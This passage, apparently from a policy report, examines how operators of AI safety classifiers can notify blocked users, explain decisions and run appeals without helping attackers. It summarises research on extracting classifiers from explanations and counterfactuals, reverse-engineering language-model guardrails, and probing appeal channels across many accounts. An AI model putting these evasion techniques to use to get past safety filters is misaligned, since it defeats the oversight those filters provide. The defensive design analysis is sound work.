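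Safety classifiers are one of the stronger cases for secrecy by this test, because the wording of a request is very easy to change. But this justifies hiding how the classifier decides, whereas Anthropic's original policy hid the decision itself. A bank may keep its scoring formula secret, but it still tells applicants whether they got the loan.

Secrecy can also harm the organisation that relies on it. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a true credit score of at least 600 and knows that applicants can raise their apparent score by up to 50 points. It sets the bar at 650, which only the people it wants can reach. If it keeps the bar secret and applicants guess that it is 620, someone with a true score of 610 will raise her score only to 620, and the lender will reject a customer it wanted. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, calls the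 extra error caused by secrecy the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions under which a lender would do better to publish its rule.

Something similar can happen with a classifier that allows only requests that look very clearly safe. Honest users could often add the missing context, but only if they know that the classifier has flagged them. The comparison is limited because unsuitable applicants in the lending example can't meet the bar, while someone seeking a weapon can invent any context. The model also uses average errors, but a single mistake about a biological weapon could outweigh thousands of unnecessary blocks. The model is a stronger argument for telling people about the decision than for publishing the rule.

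### Shadow bans and the Santa Clara Principles

Social media companies have faced the same choice over shadow bans. Supporters argue that a spammer who learns of a ban will open a new account, while one who doesn't will keep posting without an audience. But shadow bans also catch real people. In November 2015 Reddit introduced account suspensions as a transparent alternative for real users and kept shadow bans for spammers.

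The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics first published in 2018, ask companies to notify every user whose content they remove or whose account they suspend. The notice should identify the content and the rule, say how the company detected the problem and explain how to appeal. The 2021 revision extends notice to other enforcement, including ranking a post lower because it breaks the rules. It allows exceptions, such as for spam, phishing and malware, as long as the company states them in its published policies.

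Companies and users often disagree about whether shadow banning happens, partly because they define it differently. Twitter denied the practice in 2018, defining it as making posts invisible to everyone except their author, but acknowledged that it ranked some accounts' posts lower. The distinction may not matter much to a user who has lost most of her readers. Users also can't easily tell whether the platform has restricted them or people have lost interest, so some suspect restrictions that don't exist. Mowshowitz feared that users of Fable 5 would do the same.

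### When generic or delayed notice is justified

A generic notice can be enough for a single blocked request, because the person loses little and can try again. But naming the category of a blocked request rarely helps an attacker who hasn't disguised the subject. A reasonable default is therefore to name ordinary subjects, such as biology, and to use a generic notice when the block comes from a system that detects probing. If a request gets its normal answer after an extra check, the operator can leave the check unmentioned, because the person has lost only a little time.

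Delaying notice makes most sense when an operator is tracing a network of accounts and an early ban would warn the rest. The operator should then postpone the ban as well as the notice, and limit how long it waits. Quietly restricting the accounts in the meantime would leave any innocent account holders with a problem they couldn't identify or contest. The Digital Services Act would also usually prohibit hosts in the EU from imposing such restrictions without notice.

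An operator can justify not telling bulk spammers and automated accounts that they were blocked, though a real person can look like a bot. The operator can reduce the harm to people mistaken for bots by giving the account's status to anyone who asks and can show that they are human.

When operators ban people, remove their posts or reduce their reach, they should promptly tell them the rule and the main facts, because the harm grows for as long as the person doesn't know. Silently weakening answers is even harder to justify, since people may build on them or publish them. The operator also has safer options, such as refusing openly or falling back to a weaker model. If even those responses would reveal too much about the classifier's verdicts, it can block a whole subject and announce this in advance. Anthropic did almost that with biology when it launched Fable 5. The policy blocked a great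 deal of harmless work, but the people affected knew about it and could object.

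## Explaining why a particular request was blocked

If an operator names only a category when it blocks a request, the user can't tell why the classifier flagged that request and not the one before it. The operator can also state the rule it applied, point to the passage that triggered the block, or show how much each word contributed to the decision. It can also give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would have reversed the decision.

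### Four explanations of one block

Suppose a toxicology student asks a chatbot, "Why is botulinum toxin so much deadlier than snake venom, and how does the antitoxin work?" The answer is in any textbook. But the classifier gives the question a score of 0.62, and it blocks everything above 0.50. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

An explanation could name the rule that led to the block, such as a restriction on help with making or spreading toxins, and quote the passage that triggered it, such as "so much deadlier". Some filters name the rule themselves. For example, *ExpGuard* (2026) describes how Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, names the category of rule when it flags something.

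To find the weights, the operator could use LIME, a common explanation method. It deletes many combinations of words from the text, records how the classifier's confidence shifts, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For this question, LIME might give 0.30 for "botulinum toxin", 0.15 for "deadlier" and −0.08 for "antitoxin", which made the question look safer. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME's output can vary from run to run. The counterfactual is that the classifier would have allowed the question without the word "deadlier".

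Anyone who has the score and the weights can work out the counterfactual, because removing "deadlier" lowers the score to about 0.47. An operator that shows users the weights therefore gains little by withholding the counterfactual.

| Explanation | What the student can do with it | What a prober can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Argue that it doesn't cover her question | Little, unless the request disguised its subject |
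| Passage | Correct a misreading or add context | Concentrate on changing that passage |
| Weights | Little more than with the passage | Rank the words to change |
| Counterfactual | Get an answer by rewording, without showing that the block was wrong | Get a harmful request through, if the change preserves its meaning |

The more detailed explanations probably suit probers better because they make the classifier's next decision easier to predict, which is less useful to a student trying to overturn a past one. In a user study of hate-speech classifiers, *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) found that explanations strongly helped people predict a classifier's output, though they didn't make people more confident in their predictions.

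### Copying a classifier from its explanations

The first evidence that explanations help attackers came from small models. A gradient explanation shows how much the classifier's score would change if each feature changed slightly. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed out that for a linear model these numbers are the weights, so a single explanation reveals the model. When they copied a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. For two larger image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of only about ten. Smoothing the gradients, which makes them easier for people to read, made almost no difference to the attack.

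A counterfactual gives the attacker an input just across the decision boundary, which can help them train a copy of the classifier. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used counterfactuals to copy small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit default. The copies agreed with the originals on about 90% or more of cases after 250 queries, and on 93% to 98% after 1,000. An attacker could send all the queries at once and split them among several accounts. The queries don't have to resemble one another, so a detector that looks for near-duplicates would probably miss them.

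Their comparison exaggerates the advantage. Even with up to 8,059 queries, the copies they made from labels alone had a fidelity of only 71% to 89%. On the income and credit data, those copies were about as accurate as a model that always predicts the more common outcome, so the label-only attack had barely worked. Gaikwad used a stronger label-only attack in the comparison and found a smaller gap.

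In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) requested a counterfactual and then the counterfactual of that counterfactual. This pair is enough to copy a linear classifier exactly, because the midpoint between the two lies on the boundary and the line joining them is perpendicular to it. The method also produced the best copies of small neural networks with few queries, but its advantage shrank as the number of queries grew.

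Wang and colleagues suggest offering counterfactuals in only one direction as a defence. A lender would explain how a rejected applicant could succeed, but not how a successful one could fail. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, found that this restriction offers limited protection. For a linear classifier, they show that the chance of copying it exactly from *n* random queries is

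1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ,

where *v* is the share of possible inputs that the classifier rejects. If it rejects 1%, an attacker needs about 300 random queries for a 95% chance of success. But an attacker who already knows one input that the classifier rejects needs only that one. Since appeals concern blocked requests, every appellant has such an input.

| Study | Explanation | Target | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
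| Milli and colleagues | Gradient | Small image network | 10 | 95% accuracy |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Counterfactual | Small networks, three datasets | 1,000 | 93–98% fidelity |
| Wang and colleagues | Counterfactual in both directions | Linear classifier | One pair | Exact copy |
| Dissanayake and Dutta | Counterfactual for rejected inputs only | Small networks, four datasets | 400 | 94–99% fidelity |

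These query counts are low enough to weaken a limit on flagged requests. If half of 400 queries were flagged and the operator banned each account at its seventh flag, the attacker would need about 29 accounts. Copying a modern safety classifier would probably take far more queries. The networks in the three counterfactual studies had only a few dozen to a few hundred units and took tables with at most a few dozen columns as input. The network that Milli and colleagues copied with 10 queries only recognised handwritten digits.

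### Leaks about people

Like scores, explanations can reveal whose data an operator used for training. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) credit the basic finding to Shokri and colleagues (2021), who showed that the spread of values in a gradient explanation differs between training examples and new ones. How much leaks depends on the number of features and how closely the model fits its training data. A counterfactual's distance from the original input can also reveal whether that input was in the training data. In one test on loan data, this distance identified about 5% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%, but several other tests did little better than chance.

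An explanation can also expose the private data of the person who receives it. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on commercial prediction services in which someone who obtained another user's feature weights could estimate that user's private inputs, even if the user's data wasn't in the training set. An operator should therefore protect a stored explanation as carefully as the conversation it relates to.

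### Tests on language-model filters

Oksuz and colleagues found that researchers have mostly studied tables and images, and that work on text and language models is far less mature. Recent tests on language-model filters also leave the effect of explanations unclear. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, copied the filtering behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only the systems' responses. Their copies matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. Copying a filter can therefore be cheap even if the service has no explanation feature, but the study doesn't show how much more an explanation would have helped.

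The closest test of that question, *BypassGym* (2026), measured how often AI agents could get past security software that protects computers from malware. With one attempt per task, two models each succeeded on 14 of 18 tasks. Letting them retry with only pass-or-fail feedback didn't improve the total. When the feedback showed which checks had failed, one model succeeded on 15 tasks and the other on 17. Gains this small could easily be chance, but they are a reason for caution, because a list of failed checks is much like a notice that names the rule and the passage.

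### Explanations that aren't true

A user could ask the chatbot why it refused, but the reply may be wrong. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify texts and then edit each text just enough to reverse their own verdict. Small models often failed, and success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models were asked to identify their reasons first, their edits matched human reasoning more closely but reversed the verdict less often, so a more convincing explanation could be less accurate.

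If the student relied on such an explanation, she might use her appeal to defend a phrase that had nothing to do with the block. The risk is greater when a separate classifier made the decision, because the chatbot may have no information about that decision. Before quoting a passage in a notice, an operator can remove it from the request and run the classifier again internally. If the verdict doesn't change, the passage alone didn't cause the block.

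### Coarser and noisier explanations

Adding noise to explanations or generating them differently can reduce what they leak, but the results depend on the attack. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a set of methods that trim and blur explanations cut leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95%, while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. In another study, altering explanations to prevent attackers from copying the model changed the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise, were more effective. Attackers copied the model only slightly better with them than without any counterfactuals, and the counterfactuals kept some of their value to users.

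Dissanayake and Dutta also compared ways of generating counterfactuals. With 200 queries, one method designed to produce realistic examples lowered fidelity on a loan dataset from 96% to 82%. Another method with the same aim gave no protection.

All these defences are meant to stop someone from copying the classifier or learning about its training data. They do much less to prevent evasion, because an attacker needs to find only one wording that gets a harmful request past the classifier.

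### What people need in order to argue

Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) studied what people write when they contest a moderation decision, using hypothetical cases about Facebook. According to Atreja and colleagues' summary, people defended their behaviour, added context or questioned the policy. Many didn't know what to say or how to persuade a moderator. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended telling people what the reviewer will consider, for example through a structured form. They found no difference in how fair people thought the appeal designs were, but every appeal in the experiment ended unfavourably, which may have hidden any benefit.

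A rule-level reason is enough for the student to question the policy or say that it doesn't cover her question. To defend what she wrote or supply missing context, she also needs to know which part of it led to the block. The Reddit moderators who worked with Atreja and colleagues looked for signs that banned users had reflected on their behaviour and understood the community's rules. Users can't easily show either if they don't know which comment led to the ban.

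Neither study compared notices that gave only the rule with notices that also identified the passage, so the case for including the passage rests mainly on this reasoning, which is strongest for long inputs. The student can probably guess which words in a one-line question led to the block, but if she had uploaded a 32-paragraph lecture handout, the word "toxins" would hardly help her find the passage.

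She could find the offending paragraph herself by resubmitting half the handout, then half of the part that was still blocked, and so on. If only one paragraph is responsible, this takes five requests. A prober could do the same, so naming the paragraph saves each of them about five requests. Refusing to name it also pushes honest users to resubmit repeatedly, which monitoring systems treat as a sign of probing.

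*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined 12,612 messages from 94 users who had previously had messages blocked by the gaming platform's filter. These users responded by rewording later messages, and they gradually got better at evading the filter. The researchers chose them for their record of blocked messages, so the study doesn't show how common this behavior is. It does suggest that people who want to get around a filter can learn a lot from its verdicts alone.

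But the notice should name only one passage. Identifying one paragraph out of 32 reveals at most 5 bits of information. If the notice marked every offending paragraph, a prober could put a different test in each and receive up to 32 verdicts while incurring only one flag. The operator can reveal even less by naming a page or section instead of a sentence.

### Matching the explanation to the recipient

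These findings support giving different people different amounts of detail. By default, a notice would include the rule and one passage. The student's notice might read: "We blocked this under our rule on toxins because of the phrase 'so much deadlier'. If you think the rule doesn't apply, tell us what you are trying to learn." If the operator deliberately blocks some harmless questions as a safety margin, it should say so in the notice. Otherwise the student will use her appeal to try to prove that her question is harmless, which the operator may already accept.

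An operator could leave out the passage when the sender has encoded or disguised it, or when the block warrants a generic notice. For bans and removals, the operator would still have to give at least the reasons that EU law requires.

The reviewer would see much more, including the score, the weights and the counterfactual, which are useful for diagnosis. If the verdict depends entirely on the word "deadlier", the classifier has probably reacted to the question's tone rather than its content. The reviewer should treat these details as clues, since LIME's weights can change between runs.

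If the operator has checked an appellant's identity and purpose, it could give them a fuller explanation in words, such as "the classifier often confuses questions about how toxins work with questions about producing them". Few appellants need the numerical weights to make their case. Oksuz and colleagues cite an earlier review that recommends this kind of role-based access, together with query limits and monitoring. The limits still matter for verified users, because someone could steal their accounts or persuade them to share what they learn.

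Counterfactual explanations, which tell users what change would have avoided the block, are suitable when that change also removes the problem. If a marketplace rejects a listing because it contains a phone number, it can safely tell the seller to delete the number, because the listing will then comply with the rule. But someone asking about toxins can remove the alarming words from a request without changing its dangerous meaning, so the same kind of advice would help people evade the classifier.

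The main objection to this system is that it favours people with resources. A researcher at a large university can prove who she is and get fuller reasons, while a student at a small college or an independent researcher may not be able to. Those without such proof may also need the most help with an appeal, since many of Vaccaro's participants didn't know what to say.

Verification should affect only what the appellant sees, which partly answers this objection. The reviewer would have the same evidence and apply the same standard in every case, so an unverified student with a harmless question should win as often as a professor who asks it. But appellants who know why they were blocked can still write better appeals. A reviewer can narrow this gap by asking questions, such as whether the student wants to know how the toxin acts or how to obtain it. Such questions help the student supply the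 relevant facts without telling her which words to change. But they take more of the reviewer's time, and someone probing the classifier can answer them too, so the unverified student will still be at some disadvantage.

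## Designing the appeal channel

People who know why a classifier blocked them still need a way to get the decision changed. Attackers can appeal too, so an operator has to decide how many appeals to answer, how quickly to answer them, and what happens when one succeeds.

### What appeals add to ordinary blocks

Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 accounts and sends 200 requests a day from each. These requests give the attacker 200,000 yes-or-no answers a day from the classifier. If each account can also file one appeal a week, appeals add about 143 answers a day, or one for every 1,400 from ordinary requests. Davies and colleagues needed 660,000 answers against Anthropic's classifier. At these rates, collecting that many would take just over three days through ordinary requests and more than 12 years through appeals alone.

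A reply of "upheld" or "overturned" can also reveal less than the original block did, because refusals in Anthropic's API already name a category.

Most appeal decisions are also easy to predict. Anthropic received about 52,000 ban appeals in the second half of 2025 and granted 1,700, or 3.3%. At that rate, a decision reveals about 0.2 bits on average, so 143 decisions would reveal about 30 bits. A refusal reveals only 0.05 bits because the appellant probably expected it, while a successful appeal reveals almost 5.

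Successful appeals are also the ones an attacker can use, because they show what a reviewer accepts, including which explanation of the request was convincing, and not just what the software allows. If reviewers wrongly granted 2% of well-disguised appeals, the attacker's 143 appeals a day would produce about three successes. A weekly cap makes it impractical to copy the classifier through appeals, but it doesn't stop someone who needs only one approval.

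### Four features that help attackers

An appeals process becomes much more useful to attackers as an oracle if it gives instant automated answers, provides written reasons, allows unlimited resubmission, or loosens the filter for everyone when a decision is overturned.

If software decides appeals within seconds and there is no limit on how many a user can file, an attacker can appeal every block and probe the appeal system as fast as the classifier. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user of the image generator Midjourney whose appeal received a stock reply that "our AI moderator" thought the prompt probably broke the rules. A Reddit moderator interviewed by Atreja and colleagues worried that people would eventually learn how an automated review worked and tailor their answers to it.

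Written reasons add information to each appeal decision, as naming the broken rule does to a block notice, and free-text reasons can reveal even more. An attacker who is told "We would have allowed this if you had described your laboratory's safety procedures" learns what to put in the next appeal.

With unlimited resubmission, an attacker can keep trying until a reviewer makes a mistake. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one approval.

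The damage is greatest if a successful appeal changes the filter for everyone. If the operator automatically allows any wording that wins an appeal, one mistake by a reviewer lets all 1,000 accounts use that wording. An attacker could also file a series of carefully chosen appeals to shift the decision boundary in their favor.

The features are more dangerous in combination. Written reasons are fairly safe if a person decides each case once and the reply takes several days, but dangerous if the appellant can act on them and resubmit within a minute.

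### Who may appeal and what they should send

Anthropic requires banned users to log in with the banned account before opening its appeal form. This connects each appeal to an account history and keeps out people who have no decision to contest. It also excludes people who have lost access to their accounts. Someone blocked while using another company's app may have no account with the AI developer, so the developer would need to let that company appeal on the user's behalf.

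An appeal should also refer to a request already in the operator's logs. If the form accepts any pasted text, an attacker can ask a reviewer about material the classifier has never blocked. Asking for a request ID prevents this. OpenAI asks people who report repeated blocks to include the ID where available, redact their description of the task, and leave out proprietary data. Redaction protects users' secrets, but it can remove details a reviewer needs. An operator that still has the original request could instead ask for permission to read it.

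Evidence of a legitimate purpose is hard to collect fairly. A hospital pharmacist can easily get a letter from an employer, but a self-employed researcher has no employer to ask. Users appealing a single block should only have to explain their purpose in a few sentences, with documents optional. An operator can reasonably ask for more evidence before granting an account a lasting exemption, because a mistaken exemption would affect many requests.

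An operator could also charge for appeals. Atreja and colleagues mention MetaFilter, an online community that charged new members $5 and made them wait before posting. A $5 fee would cost the attacker with 1,000 accounts $5,000 a week, unless the attacker was paying with stolen cards. But it would also deter a student who wasn't sure of winning, even if the operator refunded successful appellants. Online platforms covered by the Digital Services Act can't charge for internal complaints.

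### Caps on appeals

A cap of one appeal a week would rarely affect ordinary users, but it would affect specialists. A researcher with 20 wrongful blocks a month could contest only four or five of them. The operator could let her include all 20 in one appeal and give a single decision on the group. Separate rulings on each request could reveal up to 20 bits of information, and an attacker could use them to test 20 different wordings.

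Appeals against bans need a separate allowance. Otherwise, someone who had used the week's appeal on a blocked question couldn't contest the loss of their account. Bans also need fewer repeat appeals, because the decision doesn't change from day to day. One appeal, with a second if new evidence appears, would probably be enough.

A cap on each account does little to stop an attacker who can open more accounts. When an operator has good evidence that several accounts belong to the same person, it can apply one cap to all of them. But it should let account holders dispute the link, since the evidence can be wrong.

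### Delays and batches

Delay matters most when an attacker needs one answer before choosing the next question. Take the filter with a single hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and suppose the attacker can use appeals to find which side of it a value falls on. With 1,000 answers a week, the result depends heavily on when they arrive:

- If the operator answers each appeal before the attacker files the next, every answer halves the remaining range, so a week's answers could halve it 1,000 times.
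- If the operator releases 143 answers together each day, the attacker can divide the range by 144 a day, which amounts to about 50 halvings over the week.
- If all 1,000 answers arrive together, the attacker can divide the range only by 1,001, which is about ten halvings.

Real classifiers are far more complicated, and some attacks don't adapt to earlier answers. Answering appeals in batches would delay those attacks only by the initial wait. Batching also does little against someone who files many different appeals hoping one succeeds.

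A weekly batch adds an average wait of three and a half days for honest users. That may be acceptable for a blocked question if a weaker model has already answered it. It would be much harder to justify for a removed post about an election or an account someone needs at work. Those appeals should go into a faster queue with other protections, such as fewer allowed attempts.

Any delay also needs a published limit. Gao and colleagues quote a user who said it took "a solid 5 months" to recover an OpenAI account after a ban connected with its image generator, DALL-E. Other users never received a reply. Such waits do far more harm than a few days' delay, and there is no sign that they were meant to slow attackers.

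### What to include in the reply

A reply that says only "upheld" or "overturned" reveals only one bit of information, but it leaves people whose appeals fail unsure whether anyone considered their explanation. Atreja and colleagues cite earlier research in which social media users described appealing as "speaking into a void".

An operator can reduce this frustration without revealing much more. If the block notice named a rule and a passage, the reply can repeat them and confirm that a person read the appeal. An attacker already knows the rule and the passage, so they learn only the outcome and that a person reviewed it. The reviewer can also answer a factual question, such as whether the appellant's account was hacked, without discussing what other wording would pass.

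For bans and removals, this may not be enough. Online platforms in the EU owe users a reasoned decision on a complaint, and a person who has lost an account needs to know whether new evidence could help. The operator can explain which facts it accepted and why they didn't change the result, but leave out the classifier's score and any suggested rewording.

### The scope of the remedy

A successful appeal can change the result for one item, for the appellant's account or for everyone subject to the rule.

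| Scope | Benefit to an honest user | Benefit to an attacker who wins by deception |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item | Restores one answer or post, though a similar item may be blocked tomorrow | One harmful answer or post |
| Account | Prevents repeated blocks on the same kind of work | A looser filter until the operator notices, and an account worth selling |
| Rule | Helps everyone with the same problem, including people who didn't appeal | A gap that works from any account |

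Reversing only the appealed decision is the safest default, but it can make honest users appeal repeatedly over the same issue. A toxicologist who has won three appeals about similar questions has a good case for an account-level remedy, which the operator could limit to one subject and set to expire. Changing the rule should require evidence from unrelated users and separate testing, because a single account may be trying to influence the outcome.

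For blocked prompts, an operator can also correct the user's record without releasing the answer. Suppose a reviewer decides that a question about a toxin was harmless but falls within the classifier's safety margin. The operator can remove the flag from the user's history, so that it doesn't count towards a ban, and still leave the question with the weaker model. This is only partial redress, and the operator should say so in the reply. But it protects the user from the most serious consequence of the mistake without giving an attacker the answer.

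### The Ladder mechanism

Machine-learning competitions face a similar problem. The organiser scores entrants' predictions against hidden correct answers and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. Entrants who submit repeatedly can use the changes in their scores to fit their predictions to the hidden answers, climbing the leaderboard without building a better model.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes showing an entrant a new score only when it beats their previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and an entrant's best score is 0.70. If the next submission scores 0.705, the leaderboard continues to show 0.70. If it scores 0.72, the leaderboard shows 0.72. Since scores can't exceed 1, an entrant's displayed score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions they make.

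Most replies therefore repeat a number the entrant already knows. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) gives a way to count the information the replies carry in a slightly simplified version. With a step of 0.01, the replies to a million submissions from one account can carry at most about 2,100 bits in total.

Blum and Hardt proved that the largest error in an entrant's displayed best score grows no faster than roughly

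(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3),

where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden answers used for scoring. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attack can make the error grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), which rises much faster with *k*.

Blum and Hardt tested such an attack with 4,000 hidden answers. On a leaderboard like that of the competition company Kaggle, random guesses combined according to their scores soon appeared much better than chance. On answers that the leaderboard didn't use, the same submission was no better than chance. The Ladder kept the displayed score close to chance. In a test on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder barely changed the ranking, so the restriction had little effect on honest entrants.

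The experiments used a version that sets its own margin. Zheng later found a different attack that, when the attacker had few accounts, could beat that version but not the one with a fixed margin.

### How far the Ladder helps with appeals

An appeal channel should limit how often a decision can change, as well as how often people can appeal. If someone resubmits a case without new facts, the operator can repeat its earlier decision word for word. It would review the case again only if the person provided material new evidence, such as proof that their account had been stolen. An attacker who sent the same case 50 times would then learn no more than from the first reply, while an honest appellant with new evidence could still get a new review.

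The analogy is weaker for honest users. A competitor loses little if the leaderboard doesn't register an improvement of half a percentage point, but someone whose legitimate request falls just on the wrong side of a rule needs a decision on it, even if it differs only slightly from their last request.

The Ladder also has a different purpose, which is to keep displayed scores accurate, and it still reports a large enough improvement. An attacker trying to evade a safety classifier wants that kind of clear sign that an attempt has worked. Limiting uninformative replies cannot make a wrongly granted appeal harmless.

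Multiple accounts are the most serious weakness. Blum and Hardt's simplest design keeps a separate record for each team and assumes that nobody uses several accounts. Zheng showed that the error limit grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so 1,000 accounts raise it tenfold, and keeping the original accuracy would then require about 1,000 times as many hidden answers. If the attacker uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 hidden answers, this raised the displayed score of random guesses from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions.

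Blum and Hardt also describe a more cautious design that keeps one record for each position on the leaderboard, whoever holds it. An appeals process could similarly group nearly identical requests from all accounts and give them one shared decision. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would then get one answer instead of 1,000. But an honest person's request could resemble an attacker's closely enough to be refused along with it, so reviewers would need to separate cases where the purpose or context differed.

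### AppealMod: asking for information first

An operator can also make appellants do some work before a reviewer reads their case. Atreja and colleagues tested this with AppealMod, a system they designed with volunteer Reddit moderators. The moderators had complained that a banned user could appeal in one sentence, while they spent much longer checking the user's history and asking follow-up questions.

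When a banned user appealed, AppealMod's bot replied with a link to a form. The user had to copy the reason for the ban, explain the broken rule in their own words, describe what had happened and say what they would do differently. They also had to read five comments and choose which ones the community should allow. The system hid the appeal from moderators until the user completed the form. A moderator then saw the answers and decided the appeal.

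In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, even though the ban notice had given a reason. The researchers changed the form to ask people to copy the reason from the notice, so that they would read it.

The main experiment ran from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. The researchers took 880 people who appealed and randomly assigned each to the usual process or AppealMod.

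| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals with toxic wording that reached moderators | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

AppealMod cut the number of cases moderators had to consider by 70%. Moderators replied to 80% of appeals from people who completed the form, compared with 60% under the usual process. The form typically took just under five minutes to complete, and one moderator said the answers gave context that was otherwise hard to find.

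With the form, the success rate fell from 11.0% (48 successful appeals) to 9.5% (42). The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out harm. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, so the form could have halved the number of successful appeals or increased it by almost a quarter.

The totals could also combine two opposite effects. The form gave moderators better evidence, which may have helped some people win appeals they would otherwise have lost, but it may also have led others who deserved to win to abandon their appeals. The experiment can't separate these groups because moderators didn't decide the abandoned cases.

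### Who gives up

AppealMod discouraged abusive appellants. Only 9% of people whose first message was rated toxic by an automated tool completed the form, compared with 33% of everyone else. But in about 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals, the first message had not been rated toxic.

Many of those people would probably have lost anyway, since moderators granted only about one in ten appeals in the experiment. The researchers also trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether an appeal would succeed. The odds of completing the form rose by about 40% for each ten-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of success, which suggests that people with weak appeals were less likely to complete it.

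However, the model learned which messages had persuaded moderators in the past, not which bans were wrong. Someone who writes fluent English and has time to compose a careful message may find the form easier and be more likely to get a favorable prediction from the model. Atreja and colleagues collected no demographic information and acknowledge that the English-only form may have discouraged people whose first language isn't English. They also don't know why users gave up.

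The study supports friction as a way to reduce moderators' work and exposure to abuse, but it doesn't show that friction removes only bad-faith appeals. The evidence is weaker still for people probing a safety classifier. They have a stronger reason to finish the form than someone who wants to insult a moderator, and they may write politely. Completing 143 five-minute forms a day by hand would take about 12 hours, but a language model could fill them in for very little money. The form might deter a legitimate user, such as a nurse at the end of a night shift, more than an attacker.

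An operator should therefore ask only for information that could affect the decision. It can fill in the time, model and request ID automatically, let people save an unfinished form, and accept answers in any language the service supports. It could also have reviewers check a random sample of abandoned appeals. If many deserved to succeed, the form would be blocking legitimate appeals.

### Current routes at AI companies

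AI companies generally give users a clearer way to contest an account ban than a blocked prompt or output. Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools in late 2024. Only five clearly described an appeals process outside the legal system, and most of those processes covered account restrictions. Three mentioned feedback from users who thought a blocked prompt or removed output was a mistake. The image generator DreamStudio told users unhappy with a blurred image to try another prompt.

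The researchers also analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six tools. Users of three of them described appeals that failed to help. One Midjourney user who had run into many apparent false positives didn't contact support because it "takes time and effort every time". People who post complaints aren't a representative sample, and some policies have changed since 2024, but the appeal routes Anthropic and OpenAI now describe have similar gaps.

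| Decision | Route | What the company offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bans an account | Appeal form, after logging in | Possible investigation by its Safeguards team |
| Anthropic puts an organisation on hold | "Request a review" button | Another look by the same team |
| Anthropic warns a user | Email with account details | No stated process for a decision |
| Anthropic blocks a request | "Send feedback" | Use of the report to improve safeguards |
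| OpenAI withholds one response | Thumbs-down, where available | Use of the feedback to improve its systems |
| OpenAI repeatedly blocks clearly harmless or authorised work | Support request with details of the block | No promised decision on the blocked request |

Anthropic says that replies to appeals are taking longer than usual. Being able to contest a warning is still valuable, because a user can challenge a mistaken finding before it contributes to a ban. For API customers, Anthropic links warnings to patterns across the whole account, so a customer contesting one may need records from many users.

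### Is a feedback button an appeal?

A feedback button is an appeal only if someone reconsiders the individual decision and tells the user the result. Anthropic doesn't promise either of these to people who press "Send feedback" about a block on the Fable models, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Replying only "thank you" to each report helps security because an attacker gets no new verdict, even after pressing the button thousands of times. But if the operator automatically loosened its classifier whenever enough people reported a block, an attacker could use many accounts to make the block look like a widespread mistake.

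Feedback may be adequate for one low-stakes block, especially if the user already has a good answer from another model, but not for someone who is blocked from the same kind of work every day. An operator could offer a reviewed decision after, say, five reports of similar blocks in a month. The toxicologist would qualify within a week. If each account were limited to one reviewed decision a month, an attacker with 1,000 accounts would receive about 33 a day, compared with 200,000 verdicts from ordinary requests.

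## Reviewing appeals and correcting the classifier

Reviewing a decision is worthwhile only if the review can reach a different result. Whether it can depends on who or what reviews the decision and what information they see first.

### From arrival to decision

Suppose a chemistry teacher loses her account after a classifier flags several of her questions about classroom demonstrations. When her appeal arrives, the operator should first save the flagged messages, the wording of the rule at the time and the version of the classifier that flagged them. Operators update classifiers often, and without this record a reviewer can't tell what went wrong.

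The operator then puts the appeal in a faster queue than the one for appeals over single blocked questions. If the operator reviewed the lowest classifier scores first within that queue, the people whom the classifier wrongly flagged with the highest confidence would wait longest.

A reviewer judges the messages, checks the facts in the teacher's letter and records a decision with reasons. If the teacher wins her appeal, the operator restores her account and removes the flags from her history.

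### Who decides

Running the same classifier again takes very little compute, but it normally gives the same result because the input hasn't changed. Rerunning is mainly useful after the operator has fixed a fault, because the operator can then recheck every affected case, including those nobody appealed.

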